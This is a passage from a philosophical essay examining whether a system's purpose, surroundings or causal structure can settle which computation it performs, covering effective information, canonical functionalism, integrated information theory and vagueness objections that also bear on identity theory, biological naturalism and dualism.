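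The evolutionary theories also raise the question of whether meaning helps settle what a system computes. Fresco and colleagues note that most of these theories require more than a purpose for something to represent, since hearts and wings have purposes and represent nothing. If the plankton's purpose is enough to settle what it computes, we don't need to decide whether its states represent light or food. If it isn't, a theory that builds meaning out of purpose may not settle the computation either.

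### Looking further outside

The appeals to purpose and meaning so far mostly rely on something outside the system to pick out one grouping of its states. Hemmo and Shenker argue that this leads to a regress. A system's surroundings are physical too, and we can group their states in as many ways as the system's. One feature of the surroundings may interact electromagnetically with one feature of the system, while another pair of features interacts gravitationally. We need a reason to say that the first interaction picks out the computation rather than the second, and adding more surroundings repeats the problem.

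In Fresco and colleagues' version of the robotic arm example, a low output leaves the arm below 45 degrees, a middle output puts it between 45 and 90, and a high output takes it above 90. If we count anything above 45 degrees as movement, the gate computes OR, and if we count only angles above 90, it computes AND. Appealing to the arm's movement therefore replaces a choice about how to group voltages with a choice about how to group angles. Fresco and colleagues notice this difficulty in the plankton's case, where they assume that there is a natural way to sort its movements into kinds.

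One might try to stop the regress at behaviour by saying that the signals to the muscles determine which computation the brain performs. Hemmo and Shenker reply that this turns functionalism into behaviourism, because on the simple mapping account we can always find internal states to fit the behaviour. A functionalist can avoid this result by requiring separate physical parts, as Chalmers does.

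The regress depends on Hemmo and Shenker's view that all groupings of physical states are equally real, even those that look awkward to us. If some groupings are objectively more natural than others, we can stop the regress at the first natural one. Hemmo and Shenker would rather stop it at a physical feature of the brain that is identical with the experience, which makes the brain's computation irrelevant to what experience is.

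### Parts that hold together

Shiller's proposal relies on such natural groupings. He imagines a computer that represents the whole state of a human brain as one enormous number and looks up the next number in a table. Under a complicated enough interpretation, facts about the number correspond to the states of individual neurons, so the computer has the brain's functional organisation. He also imagines an arrow that points to one frozen brain after another on a wall, so that the state of the brain it points to changes as a living brain's would. Shiller finds it plausible that neither system is conscious.

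He concludes that the parts of a conscious system need *integrity*, meaning some unity apart from the roles they play. He offers seven more specific requirements that might capture this:

- The parts should be distinguishable at a single moment, without our having to trace what they do.
- The states of the parts should have a fairly simple relation to the underlying matter.
- The parts should bring about changes through their own powers, not wait for something else to update them.
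- The same matter should play the same role over time.
- Small disturbances shouldn't change which states the parts are in.
- Physical differences should correspond to functional differences in an orderly way.
- It should be settled which matter makes up a part while the part is playing its role.

Shiller finds the case for each requirement fairly weak and is unsure how much most of them matter. Together they would exclude Putnam's rocks and probably most of Stoica's disordered minds, whose states correspond to scrambled collections of physical states. But they don't help with Shagrir's gate, because both of its groupings use neighbouring voltages in the same wires and neither seems to have more integrity. Perhaps the three-valued description has more integrity than either, because it joins no ranges together, but then appealing to integrity gives the same answer as Piccinini's principle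 and has the same difficulty with brains.

Integrity also comes in degrees. Shiller compares an army, whose condition depends fairly directly on its soldiers and weapons, with a corporation, whose condition depends on contracts, laws and people's intentions. Many possible systems fall between the two, with no obvious point at which the relation to the underlying matter becomes too complicated. He acknowledges that Chalmers objected to naturalness requirements for this reason, and suggests that physicalist functionalists may have to accept that consciousness is vague. Functionalists can therefore appeal to integrity only if they have already given up the determinacy premise.

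Dung and Kersten raise a different objection, based on what integrity would imply about computers. A computer may store the same neural network in different parts of its memory on different occasions, and the stored numbers do nothing until a processor reads them. Shiller thinks ordinary computers may therefore be unable to be conscious, even if they run the right program. Dung and Kersten reply that if integrity is a requirement on all computation, laptops don't compute, which is absurd. If it is a requirement only on the computation that matters for consciousness, they find it unmotivated, like saying that bricks and planks make up houses in two different senses of "make up".

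A functionalist could answer that integrity is an extra condition on consciousness, not a special kind of implementation. This answer avoids the objection about houses, but it gives up the claim that carrying out the right computation is all there is to being conscious. Two machines could genuinely run the same program, yet only the one with steadier parts would be conscious.

### What each repair costs

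Computational theories of consciousness are attractive because the computation is supposed to make a difference to what a system does, run on many materials, and be carried out by only a modest number of things. Percy argues that the existing ways of dealing with arbitrary descriptions tend to weaken at least one of these three claims. The clearest example is the choice of where a system ends.

| Way to settle a system's boundary | What it weakens | Why |
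|---|---|---|
| Require a sharp physical boundary, such as one created by quantum entanglement | Independence from material | A computer can simulate entanglement without being entangled |
| Count only interactions of one physical kind | Independence from material | Ordinary computers combine electricity, magnetism and light |
| Count every system that contains the right computation | The ability to deny consciousness to most things | A person together with a nearby river contains the person's computation |
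| Count only the most conscious of several overlapping systems | Causal relevance | Being the most conscious adds nothing to what the parts already do |

The same problems arise when we choose between groupings. Dewhurst distinguishes digits by their physical states, which makes computation depend on the material that implements it. Appealing to purpose or history makes it harder to explain how pain could be causally relevant, because a person and an exact duplicate without ancestors would act in the same way even if only the person felt pain. If we accept every grouping, we also have to accept all the minds that those groupings imply.

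Percy leaves open whether a repair could succeed. The right computation might be very rare, or consciousness might begin only at some threshold of complexity. But Percy objects that nobody has yet specified such a computation or explained why the threshold should produce experience.

If one of the three promises has to go, Percy would give up the third and accept that consciousness is nearly everywhere. We may be reluctant to accept this because our ability to detect minds evolved to help us deal with other people and animals, and detecting minds we can't interact with wouldn't have helped with that. This may be the most consistent option, but it doesn't single out one computation, and it leaves a functionalist who wanted to avoid a second mind in the brain with many more minds.

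## Can a system's own causal structure settle which computation counts?

A functionalist who thinks that exact physical duplicates must have the same experience needs something inside the system, rather than its ancestry or surroundings, to determine which computation counts. The obvious candidate is the way the system's parts affect one another.

Under Chalmers's principle of organisational invariance, any two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have exactly the same kinds of experience. Chalmers supported the principle with the fading qualia argument. He required a description fine enough to determine how the system behaves and would behave in other circumstances, and he usually wrote about neurons. But a description of the molecules is also fine enough, and perhaps a description coarser than neurons would be too.

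This looseness matters little when we compare two systems. If a neuron-by-neuron match guarantees the same experience, so does a molecule-by-molecule match, because systems that match molecule by molecule also match neuron by neuron.

A single system can have two organisations. Shagrir's machine implements one automaton if we divide its voltages at 5 volts and another if we divide them at 2.5. Both automata have the same number of gates, so we can't choose between them by preferring the finer one. If each organisation is enough for an experience, the machine has both experiences. A functionalist who wants to avoid this result needs a reason to discount one of the organisations.

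### One voltage record, several readings

Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks nothing in the machine could supply such a reason. In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, he accepts that it is a physical fact that a transistor settles at about 5 volts by itself. He argues that people often confuse this with treating 2.0 volts and 2.1 volts as the same symbol, which requires someone to define the alphabet of symbols. The change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real event with real causes, but it changes nothing in the computation.

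Lerchner calls the person who draws up the alphabet a mapmaker. He argues that a mapmaker must already be conscious, since we form concepts by finding what our experiences have in common. He concludes that consciousness has to exist before any computation, and that functionalists have the order backwards.

Lerchner's main example is a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages. With one key, the series is a melody, which his diagram labels as Beethoven's Fifth. With other keys, it is the same melody backwards or a stream of stock prices. If we divide the voltages more finely or coarsely, it may be noise. He concludes that nothing about the voltages favours any of these readings.

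Even a single record limits how we can read it, though. The symphony opens with three Gs and an E flat. If one voltage stands for G and another for E flat, the device begins with the pattern *aaab*. We can read this pattern as any other pair of notes, or as three equal prices followed by a different one, by changing what each voltage stands for. We can't read it as the same four notes backwards, because *a* would have to stand for E flat the first time and for G after that. The backward reading works only if we change what a voltage stands for partway through, or if the device never repeats a state, as Putnam's proof assumed.

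### Labels, partitions and grain

Ma and Kanai reply that finding a system's computation involves three different kinds of choice, which they call tiers.

| Tier | What one chooses | Example | Can the choice be wrong about the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (i) Labels | Names for states | Calling a voltage "1", "G" or "$40" | No |
| (ii) Partitions | The system's boundary, the variables that describe it, and the interventions to consider | Firing rates or membrane potentials | Yes, if the effects it predicts don't occur |
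| (iii) Grain | The resolution at which to analyse the system's causes and effects | Single neurons or groups of them | Yes, because a rule applied to the system's dynamics selects it |

Ma and Kanai think the Beethoven example applies only to tier (i). Renaming a voltage doesn't change what would happen if someone raised it, but a scientist who picks out the wrong variables will predict effects that never appear. Lerchner anticipated this kind of answer and argued that we are already making a map when we identify a physical state as a "readout" or a "hidden state". Ma and Kanai reply that naming a state is different from finding out what it does.

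This seems a good answer to the Beethoven and stock-price readings. It doesn't deal with the noise reading, which depends on dividing the voltages differently and so involves a choice of partition or grain. Ma and Kanai omit that reading when they describe the example, but it is the one most like Shagrir's regrouping.

They also set two conditions for any computation that could matter to consciousness. It must stay the same under every renaming that leaves the dynamics unchanged, as a triangle's angles stay the same when we rotate the axes. It must also consist of variables that constrain one another and respond in characteristic ways when someone interferes with them.

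A bimetallic strip, which bends as it warms, meets the first condition but not the second, because on a simple description it has only one variable. A lookup table that stores another system's answers also fails the second. A Hopfield network, whose units settle into stored patterns and return to them after small disturbances, meets both. Ma and Kanai offer the conditions as necessary, not sufficient, so they don't suggest that the network is conscious.

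Both automata in Shagrir's machine could meet these conditions, if the machine has enough feedback among its parts. The 2.5-volt and 5-volt thresholds are equally physical, and each description correctly predicts what would happen if someone changed an input. The plurality version of the argument needs only two correct partitions, so Ma and Kanai's demonstration that a partition can be wrong doesn't refute it. Ma and Kanai admit that tier (iii) gives an answer only after someone has made the choices in tier (ii), and they don't claim that the system itself makes those choices. They expect evidence to narrow the choices down, but it couldn't do so in this machine, because both descriptions make only true predictions.

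Bishop and Nasuto object that Ma and Kanai have merely moved the abstraction from labels to causal structure, since two systems with different physical constitutions could share a causal structure. A functionalist can welcome that possibility. But describing a causal structure requires ignoring some physical differences, and we still need a rule for deciding which ones to ignore.

### Merging states that behave alike

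*Canonical Functionalism* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) gives a mathematical rule for which differences between a system's states to ignore. Let *b*ₓ(*w*) be the output the system gives if it starts in state *x* and then receives the series of inputs *w*. Two states *x* and *y* count as the same if *b*ₓ(*w*) = *b*ᵧ(*w*) for every possible *w*. The system's canonical functional structure is what remains after discarding the states it can't reach and merging those that count as the same. Kanai and Ma prove that any two systems with the same complete input-output behaviour have the same canonical structure.

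Their example is a machine that shows whether it has received an even or odd number of 1s.

| State | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 | Display |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | c | even |
| b | a | d | even |
| c | d | a | odd |
| d | c | b | odd |

States a and b both show "even". An input of 0 takes each of them to the other, and a 1 takes them to c and d, which both show "odd". Any series of inputs produces the same displays from a as from b, so we merge them, and we merge c and d for the same reason. A 0 then leaves the machine in the same state and a 1 switches it between the two that remain, so it has the same structure as a lamp with a push-button.

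Kanai and Ma treat the difference between a and b as a hardware detail. But the machine switches between the pair a, c and the pair b, d whenever it receives a 0, and only then. If it starts in a, it is in a or c exactly when it has received an even number of 0s. Suppose the machine also has a light that is on in a and c. Its canonical structure then depends on whether we count the light as an output.

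| Output | Number of states after merging | What the machine keeps track of |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | Nothing |
| The display | 2 | Whether the number of 1s is even |
| The light | 2 | Whether the number of 0s is even |
| Both | 4 | Both |

The method settles which computation counts only after we have fixed this interface of inputs and outputs. Kanai and Ma acknowledge this, and think a theory of consciousness has to justify its choice of interface. For a brain, the outputs might be muscle movements, signals leaving the cortex, or any activity that another part of the brain can detect. Someone who doesn't yet know which computation matters may have no good reason to prefer one of these.

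### Looking inside the machine

The canonical structure also omits how a system produces its outputs. A table with an entry for every possible history of inputs would have the same canonical structure as a person if it gave the same outputs in every case. Kanai and Ma think that anyone who identifies consciousness with the canonical structure must accept that such a table would be conscious, though they don't claim that it would be.

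Kanai and Ma (2026) try to improve on this method in a follow-up, *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*. They treat the earlier method as a special case limited to a system's outer boundary. The new method also accounts for what happens inside the system when someone interferes with its internal parts.

Suppose a machine has two registers, *x* and *y*, which each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, *x* takes the old value of *y*, and *y* becomes the XOR of the old value of *x* and the input. The output is *x*. We could build this machine with two registers that it overwrites at each step, or as a long chain of gates with a fresh pair of registers for each step. The two devices give the same outputs for any series of inputs short enough for the chain. But to hold *y* at 1 from some step onward, we have to fix only one part in the first device and a whole row of parts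 in the chain. The possible interventions don't match one to one, so the devices have different structures under the new method.

This is an improvement for functionalists who care how a system gets from input to output, but it doesn't tell them which grain to use. A system can have several acceptable partitions at different grains, and Kanai and Ma say they have no rule for choosing among them. They also allow that a system might be conscious at more than one grain at once, which would bring back the possibility of several minds in one brain.

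### Five levels of description

Shamil Chandaria and colleagues look for the right level of description by comparing theories of consciousness. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, they define the critical level as the coarsest description that still includes every difference relevant to consciousness.

They distinguish five levels, from coarse to fine: a system's behaviour, the program it runs, the physical causal structure that runs the program, the living organism, and the organism together with its environment. Behaviourists think behaviour is the critical level, and computational functionalists think the program is. Canonical functionalism seems to belong at the level of behaviour, because a system's complete input-output behaviour determines its canonical structure. The follow-up version fits better at the level of physical causal structure.

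Chandaria and colleagues include a level in their hierarchy only if some serious theory treats it as critical and the next coarser level can't express what matters on that theory. They don't claim that nature contains exactly five levels, and they note that the mathematics of coarse description alone would allow ten or a hundred. The hierarchy therefore helps show where theories disagree, but it provides no way for the system itself to determine which level counts.

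It also does little to answer the plurality version, since both of the automata in Shagrir's machine are at the level of programs. Choosing the coarsest description that is fine enough for an experience doesn't help either, because neither of Shagrir's two ways of grouping the voltages is coarser than the other. If both contained enough for an experience, there would be two coarsest descriptions.

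### Choosing the grain with the most effective information

A rule that uses the system's dynamics to select a grain might do better. Ma and Kanai mention the neuroscientist Erik Hoel's proposal to choose the grain with the most *effective information*. This measures how much we learn about a system's next state, on average, from knowing which state someone has just put it in.

Suppose a system has *n* states. Let *p*ᵢⱼ be the probability that it goes to state *j* if we put it in state *i*, and let *m*ⱼ be the average of those probabilities over all *n* starting states. Then, in bits,

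EI = (1/*n*) Σᵢ Σⱼ *p*ᵢⱼ log₂(*p*ᵢⱼ / *m*ⱼ).

EI is high when each state leads reliably to a different successor. Noisy transitions lower it, as does having many states lead to the same successor.

For example, a system might have four states, where D always leads to D, while A, B and C each lead to A, B or C with equal probability. Every *m*ⱼ is then ¼. A, B and C each contribute log₂(4/3), or about 0.415, and D contributes log₂ 4, which is 2. EI is the average of the four, about 0.81 bits. If A, B and C are merged into a single state, the system has two states and always stays in the one it is in, so each contributes log₂ 2 and EI is exactly 1 bit. The coarser description has higher EI because it ignores the random transitions among A, B and C and keeps the only reliable difference, which is between D and the other three.

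We can apply the same measure to gates by setting each input at random. For a perfectly reliable gate, EI equals the uncertainty about the output before we know the inputs. The table compares Shagrir's gate with the one that Papayannopoulos and colleagues read as either XOR or OR.

| Gate | Three ranges kept separate | Middle grouped with low | Middle grouped with high |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND/OR gate | 0.99 bits | AND: 0.81 bits | OR: 0.81 bits |
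| XOR/OR gate | 1.39 bits | XOR: 1.00 bit | OR: 0.81 bits |

On Hoel's measure, the AND and OR readings of Shagrir's gate score exactly the same, but the tie doesn't matter because the description with three ranges scores higher than both. That description also scores highest for the other gate. Piccinini's maximal-task principle gives the same answer, but Hoel's measure has the advantage of penalising distinctions that only add noise, so a functionalist who adopts it needn't count every small chemical difference in a brain as part of the computation. The measure gives that functionalist a definite answer for these gates at least, though gates are far simpler than brains.

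### Only the maximum counts

Integrated information theory uses a different quantity, integrated information, which is roughly how much of a system's causal power over itself disappears if we treat the system as separate parts. The theory's exclusion postulate adds that consciousness exists only at the grain where this quantity is highest, even if another grain comes close.

A functionalist could borrow the postulate without accepting the rest of the theory. Two qualifying computations would then not imply two minds, because the computation with the lower value would produce no experience.

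Kanai and Ma don't assume exclusion, and they question how its defenders apply it. Integrated information theorists usually treat a computer's hardware elements as its basic units, but Kanai and Ma think a genuine unit might be a combination of several elements. The choice of units matters because we can't find the highest value of integrated information until we know which candidates to compare.

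The postulate also has large consequences for simulated brains. The organisation that a simulation shares with a brain exists at a coarser grain than the computer's circuits. If the circuits have the higher value, the simulated organisation contributes no experience, even if functionalists consider that organisation sufficient for it.

### Ties and small changes

Choosing the grain with the highest effective information may not settle on one grain, because more than one can have the highest value. Suppose A, B and C in the four-state system are less noisy than before. Each now has some probability of staying where it is, and otherwise moves to one of the other two with equal probability. D still never changes. The table gives the effective information in bits.

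| Chance that A, B or C stays put | All four states separate | Two of A, B and C merged | A, B and C all merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 0.811 | 0.918 | 1 |
| 62% | 0.996 | 1.014 | 1 |
| 70% | 1.114 | 1.077 | 1 |

At a probability of 62 per cent, it is best to merge two of the three noisy states, but all three possible pairs (A and B, A and C, B and C) score the same. The tie comes from the system's symmetry, so it persists at every probability from about 60 to 65 per cent.

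Favoring finer descriptions wouldn't break the tie, because none of the three is finer than the others. The system may have three minds if all three count, but if none counts, a system could lose its experience just by being too symmetrical.

Perfect symmetry is presumably rare in brains, and we could break this tie by making A slightly more reliable than B and C. But that slight difference would then decide which organisation matters for experience. Small changes can move the maximum even without a tie. Raising the chance of staying put from 64 to 65 per cent moves it from a description with three states to the one with four.

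The result also depends on how far ahead we look. When A has a 70 per cent chance of still being A after one step, the description with four states scores higher over that step. Over two steps, that chance falls to 53.5 per cent, and the description with two states scores higher, with 1 bit against 0.90. Kanai and Ma list the time scale among the things a theorist has to settle in advance. Looking for the maximum over time scales as well would tend to favour the shortest steps and finest states, because a system that changes continuously hardly changes at all in a very short time.

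It is also unclear why EI, rather than some other measure, should matter for experience. Dividing EI by its maximum for the number of states, for example, would measure how efficiently a description captures causes rather than how much it captures. At 70 per cent and one step ahead, the four-state description has 1.114 bits out of a possible 2, or 56 per cent, while the two-state description has 1 bit out of a possible 1. The four-state description therefore has the higher total, but the two-state description has the higher proportion. Both seem reasonable measures of causal structure, and neither has any obvious connection with whether a system feels pain.

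Ma and Kanai accept that different rules can select different grains, and that the choice of rule depends on what one thinks consciousness is. They hope to test the competing theories against people's brains and behaviour, which might rule out some candidates. But if two grains are always present together in people, we cannot learn from any report of pain which one matters, just as Papineau could not learn from any report whether pain was P or S.

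### Borderline cases at the chosen grain

If someone found a convincing rule that selected exactly one grain in every system, the plurality version would lose its main support. If the rule also chose among overlapping systems, it would deal with the problem of boundaries too.

The vagueness version would survive, because a rule for where to look for the right organisation doesn't settle how much of it is enough. Even if the subsystems of Schwitzgebel's robot are definitely the right grain, for example, it is still unsettled whether reaching half of them is enough. Likewise, a worn gate can have an exact error rate and still be a borderline AND gate, because the AND table contains no probabilities.

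Kanai and Ma run into this difficulty when they allow for approximation. No two real systems have exactly the same causal structure, so Kanai and Ma assume that small differences in structure make only small differences to experience. In their formula, the difference in experience is at most a fixed number *L* times the difference in structure.

Suppose *L* is 10, and the difference between being conscious and not being conscious counts as 1. Then two systems whose structures differ by less than 0.1 must either both be conscious or both not be. Now take a series of systems running from a healthy brain to a heap of sand, each differing from the next by 0.05. If the brain is conscious, then so is every other system in the series, including the sand.

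This is the sorites paradox again. Kanai and Ma make the assumption only for a suitable class of systems, so they could exclude the ones near the boundary of consciousness. But then the assumption wouldn't cover the borderline cases. They could instead let consciousness come in degrees between 0 and 1, but they would then have to give up the idea that a system either has experience or doesn't. To get rid of the borderline cases, a functionalist would need an exact threshold as well as an exact grain, and would have to explain why that threshold matters.

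### Is the result still computational functionalism?

Two machines can run the same program equally well even though their components behave differently. The first machine's components are noisy in ways that never affect the program, while even the tiny details of the second machine's components follow strict rules. The maximum may then fall at the program's grain in the first machine and at a finer grain in the second.

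Suppose the four-state system, when in A, B or C, has either a 33 or a 70 per cent chance of staying in that state at the next step. In both cases it perfectly implements the same simple two-state automaton. But over one step, the two-state description has the most effective information only when the chance is 33 per cent. If the same thing happened with a program that was supposed to produce toothache, both machines would run the program but only the one with the 33 per cent chance would have toothache, so running the program would not be enough to produce it.

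This conflicts with organisational invariance if we describe organisation at the level of the program. One could restore the principle by counting details below that level, including noise, as part of "fine-grained" organisation. But the principle would then guarantee the same experience only in systems that match in far more than their computations.

Campero and colleagues distinguish the letter of computational functionalism from its spirit. Algorithms are usually defined just by transitions between states, so a theory that adds a requirement about architecture violates the letter of the view, though arguably not its spirit. A theory that requires a physical organisation only certain materials can have violates both. The maximum rule doesn't tie consciousness to neurons or any other material, so it stays close to the spirit.

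Ma and Kanai allow that some readers may regard intrinsic computational functionalism as closely related to computational functionalism rather than a version of it. That seems the better description of any view that adds a maximum rule. Under such a rule, whether a system has an experience depends partly on how its computation compares with everything else going on in the same matter, and that comparison isn't part of the computation.

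## Does the argument also count against rivals of computational functionalism?

An argument against computational functionalism is a reason to prefer a rival only if the rival doesn't face the same argument. Antony's conditional also covers the identity theory and common forms of dualism. The six-line derivation isn't specific to computational functionalism either, because it doesn't depend on I standing for a computation. We can let I stand for any property that someone identifies with consciousness, and the three premises will still conflict as long as that property can have borderline cases.

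| Proposed account of being conscious | Possible borderline case |
|---|---|
| Implementing the right computation | A machine whose gates make the right transition less and less often |
| Having neural oscillations of about 40 cycles per second | A brain whose oscillations are drifting out of that range |
| Having a self-maintaining metabolism | A cell that is slowly failing to replace its own parts |
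| Having whatever physical state accompanies experience in people | A fetal brain in which that state is still forming |

### Brain states

The second account in the table simplifies a hypothesis that Francis Crick and Christof Koch proposed in 1990. Perkins suggests that it may be vague whether oscillating at 39.87 cycles per second counts as a kind of experience. The brain definitely oscillates at that frequency, so the vagueness is in what counts as experience, but this makes no difference to the derivation. Another proposal is that pain is a certain kind of looping activity in one layer of the cortex, and presumably some activity only just qualifies.

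To find borderline cases of functional properties, Perkins also suggests starting with a state that is definitely an experience and removing parts of its functional role until it is unclear whether it is still an experience. The method works just as well if we remove neurons instead.

Physics offers an identity theorist many exact properties that might be consciousness, and choosing among them looks no easier than choosing a standard of reliability for a computer. For example, oscillating at between 35 and 45 cycles per second is an exact property, and so is oscillating at between 35.1 and 45. If consciousness is precise, it can be at most one of these, and something has to make the word "conscious" refer to the right property. Simon, who thinks the word is precise, admits that his argument gives materialists no way to find that property. He notes that materialists already have to explain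 how the word refers to a physical property even if it is vague. But if the word is precise, they also have to explain how it singles out one of the many similar candidates that a vague word could leave open.

Some defences of brain-based theories, such as Mogensen's reply to the fading qualia argument, require consciousness to have vague boundaries. Anyone who relies on that reply can't also use the determinacy premise against functionalists.

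### Is metabolism all-or-nothing?

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth instead resists the fading qualia argument by doubting that a silicon chip could do a neuron's job. Nitric oxide, for example, carries signals in the brain by diffusing freely through cell membranes, so chips would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. Some neurons also seem to fire partly to prevent a build-up of damaging chemicals, so their signalling helps keep them alive.

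Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He thinks the brain perceives by predicting its sensory signals and correcting its errors, and that it uses the same method to keep the body's temperature, blood pressure and so on within safe limits. Individual cells also regulate themselves and constantly rebuild their own parts. Seth finds no level in a brain at which the processes that keep it alive end and information processing begins.

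He also assumes that there is a fact of the matter about whether something is conscious, so he seems to accept the determinacy premise. That premise doesn't contradict biological naturalism as he defines it, because he takes life to be necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. Together they imply only that anything on the borderline of life is definitely not conscious. A functionalist could avoid contradiction in the same way by claiming only that the right computation is necessary for consciousness.

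The conflict arises again when we ask which conditions are sufficient for consciousness. Seth suggests that conscious creatures may be those that combine many kinds of signals from the body and its surroundings to guide actions that matter for survival, which a creature can do to a greater or lesser extent. He also writes that implementing the brain's mechanisms "at the right level of granularity" would by definition produce consciousness. But an engineer could partly implement those mechanisms, and Seth allows that the line between simulating a mechanism and implementing it need not be sharp.

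He leaves open what counts as living. The review of Tye's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that many people in the nineteenth century would have denied that anything could be borderline alive, because they thought life required a vital force that a thing either has or lacks. We now accept viruses as borderline cases.

Bishop and Nasuto deny that the boundary of life is vague. On their view, metabolic physicalism, consciousness depends on a closed metabolism, in which the activity of the whole organism produces and maintains each of its parts. They rely on the biologist Robert Rosen and his student Aloisius Louie, who described organisms as abstract networks of mappings. A network of this kind is either closed or not, so Bishop and Nasuto conclude that "there is no partial closure" and that adding mechanical parts one at a time will never produce a living thing.

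This would give consciousness the sharp boundary that the determinacy premise requires. But the result is about abstract networks, and the rules of a finite-state automaton are just as exact. Vagueness arises when we ask whether a physical object, whether a cell or a computer, fits the abstract description.

Suppose a cell makes 100 molecules of an essential enzyme every hour, and a tenth of its supply breaks down each hour. It will have about 1,000 molecules on average. If production falls to one molecule every ten hours, the average falls to one, and the cell has none about 37 per cent of the time. Does the cell still maintain this enzyme? The abstract network either has a link from the cell's activity to the enzyme or doesn't, but in the chemistry there is only a rate. If any rate above zero is enough, a cell that made one molecule in a million years would count as maintaining its supply,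 and there would be links almost everywhere, because so many reactions have some tiny chance of happening. Any higher threshold seems as arbitrary as an exact error rate for a logic gate.

Bishop and Nasuto's objection to Ma and Kanai is that "the right organisation" is only an abstract type, but "a closed metabolism" describes a type too. They say they claim only that each particular experience is identical with some particular physical process, and that these processes may differ between organisms. But we can't identify which processes are experiences from this claim alone. When they explain what makes a process the right one, they appeal to closure, which many different organisms share.

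### Choosing a physical quantity

The plurality version looks more specific to computation, because it depends on how easily one system can carry out several computations. Hemmo and Shenker think only an identity theory can solve this problem.

They start from statistical mechanics, which distinguishes a system's complete physical state from partial descriptions of it, such as its volume or how its energy is distributed among its particles. They call the properties these partial descriptions use macrovariables. Two complete states can have the same volume but different voltages, so grouping states by volume gives different groups than grouping them by voltage. There are infinitely many macrovariables, and assigning 1s and 0s to a computer means choosing some of them.

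Hemmo and Shenker propose that one of the brain's macrovariables is identical with the person's experience, though the others are just as real. They accept the consequence that the same experience can't occur in creatures with no relevant physical property in common. If human pain and octopus pain had nothing physical in common, they argue, only a list could specify which physical states are pains, and the existence of that list would be a non-physical fact. So if an octopus and a person both feel pain, they must share a macrovariable.

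But on Hemmo and Shenker's account, the mental macrovariable differs from the others only in being identical with the experience. A functionalist could try to make the same claim about computations, that only one of them is the experience.

Identity theorists have one advantage over functionalists. Functionalists say that a computation sufficient for toothache is sufficient wherever it occurs, under any acceptable grouping of physical states, so both computations in Shagrir's machine count. An identity theorist can instead say that toothache is a particular electrical property defined by dividing the voltages at 5 volts. Dividing them at 2.5 volts then has no bearing on whether the machine has toothache. Functionalists can't say the same without tying the computation to one kind of material.

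This doesn't guarantee that a brain has only one mind. If toothache is one macrovariable and a pleasant warmth is another, a brain could have both, and we would again have to ask whether one subject feels both or two subjects feel one each. The identity theorist just has fewer candidates to consider, since most macrovariables aren't experiences. Hemmo and Shenker say that each of us seems to have a single whole mind. Their theory can accommodate this only if the right macrovariables happen to be the mental ones.

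It would also be hard to find out which ones those are. If the firing rate of certain neurons and the strength of the electric field around them always rise and fall together in people, Papineau's problem about P and S also arises for these two properties, both of which are plainly physical.

The argument gives less help to theories that add physical detail but stop short of identity theory. Seth, in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, observes that an algorithm stays the same whether its steps are a microsecond or a million years apart, while living things have to keep going in real time. A theory that includes exact timing will rule out many strange implementations. But both computations in Shagrir's machine run in the same wires at the same speed, so we can't use timing to choose between them. Hemmo and Shenker also apply their theorem to functionalist theories that define mental states by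 their causes and effects in general, not just by computations.

Biological theories have their own version of the boundary problem. A human body maintains itself, but so does each of its cells. If a closed metabolism is enough for consciousness, one person contains an enormous number of conscious subjects. Bishop and Nasuto write that consciousness is an intrinsic property of living systems, so they may accept this. If they don't, they need a rule for choosing among overlapping living things, just as functionalists need one for overlapping computers.

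### The price of precision

Anyone who wants to keep the determinacy premise needs a theory on which consciousness has no borderline cases. Several theories promise this.

Tye's answer is a form of panpsychism. He distinguishes ordinary consciousness from consciousness\*, a bare feeling with no content that belongs to every basic particle. Human experience arises when particles form representations that are "poised" to guide action and thought. Consciousness\* then passes from the particles to the whole, and what the state represents determines what the experience is like. When someone sees a tomato, the redness of the experience comes from representing red. Rocks and trees have no poised representations, so they have no experience as wholes, even though their particles have consciousness\*. Tye compares this to a play, which may or may not be elegant as a whole when all its acts are elegant.

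On Tye's view, all particles have consciousness\*, so no particle is a borderline case. But the question about snails and fetuses is whether the whole creature is conscious, and Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports that Tye admits it can be vague whether a creature's parts form a poised representation. The original derivation therefore applies again, with C as "the whole has consciousness\*" and I as "its parts form a poised representation". Tye insists that it is always definite whether the whole has consciousness\*, so some borderline arrangements must have it while others that are almost the same don't. The reviewer objects that this is the same arbitrariness Tye complains of in physicalist theories.

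Tye could instead say that only consciousness\* is precise and that the consciousness of whole creatures is vague. This would be consistent, but the determinacy premise would then be false of snails, fetuses and people, so it could not be used against functionalism. Other panpsychists could avoid a boundary only by counting every collection of particles, however scattered, as a subject.

Integrated information theory gets its precision from mathematics. It identifies an experience with a system's cause-and-effect structure where integrated information reaches a maximum, and whether that quantity is greater than zero has a definite answer. Seth explains that, on this theory, a network whose signals only travel forwards has no consciousness, while one with the right kind of feedback has some, whatever it is made of.

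One problem for integrated information theory is that two systems can behave identically even if only one is conscious. Kanai and Ma's two-register machine has feedback, while the chain of gates that gives the same outputs has none. If the feedback were of the right kind, the machine would have some experience and the chain would have none. Another problem is that the theory requires very little integrated information for consciousness. If we gradually weaken the feedback in a simple device, its integrated information may shrink to almost nothing and still be above zero. The theory then implies that the device is conscious, unless it is part of a larger system with a higher value. And if two slightly different formulas for integrated information fit the evidence equally well, we need a reason to think that one of them is the true measure of experience.

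Dualists can also have a sharp boundary. Perkins considers a strong form of dualism on which kinds of experience are among the fundamental properties, the basic ones on which everything else depends. On this view, every fundamental property is either physical or a kind of experience, but not both. Perkins thinks the line between fundamental and non-fundamental properties is also precise, because nobody seems able to construct a gradual series from one to the other.

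Suppose it is vague whether some property Q is a kind of experience. If Q is definitely not fundamental, then it definitely isn't a kind of experience. If Q is definitely fundamental, then either it is physical, and so definitely not a kind of experience, or it definitely is one. Either way, it isn't vague whether Q is a kind of experience, so strong dualism rules out borderline consciousness.

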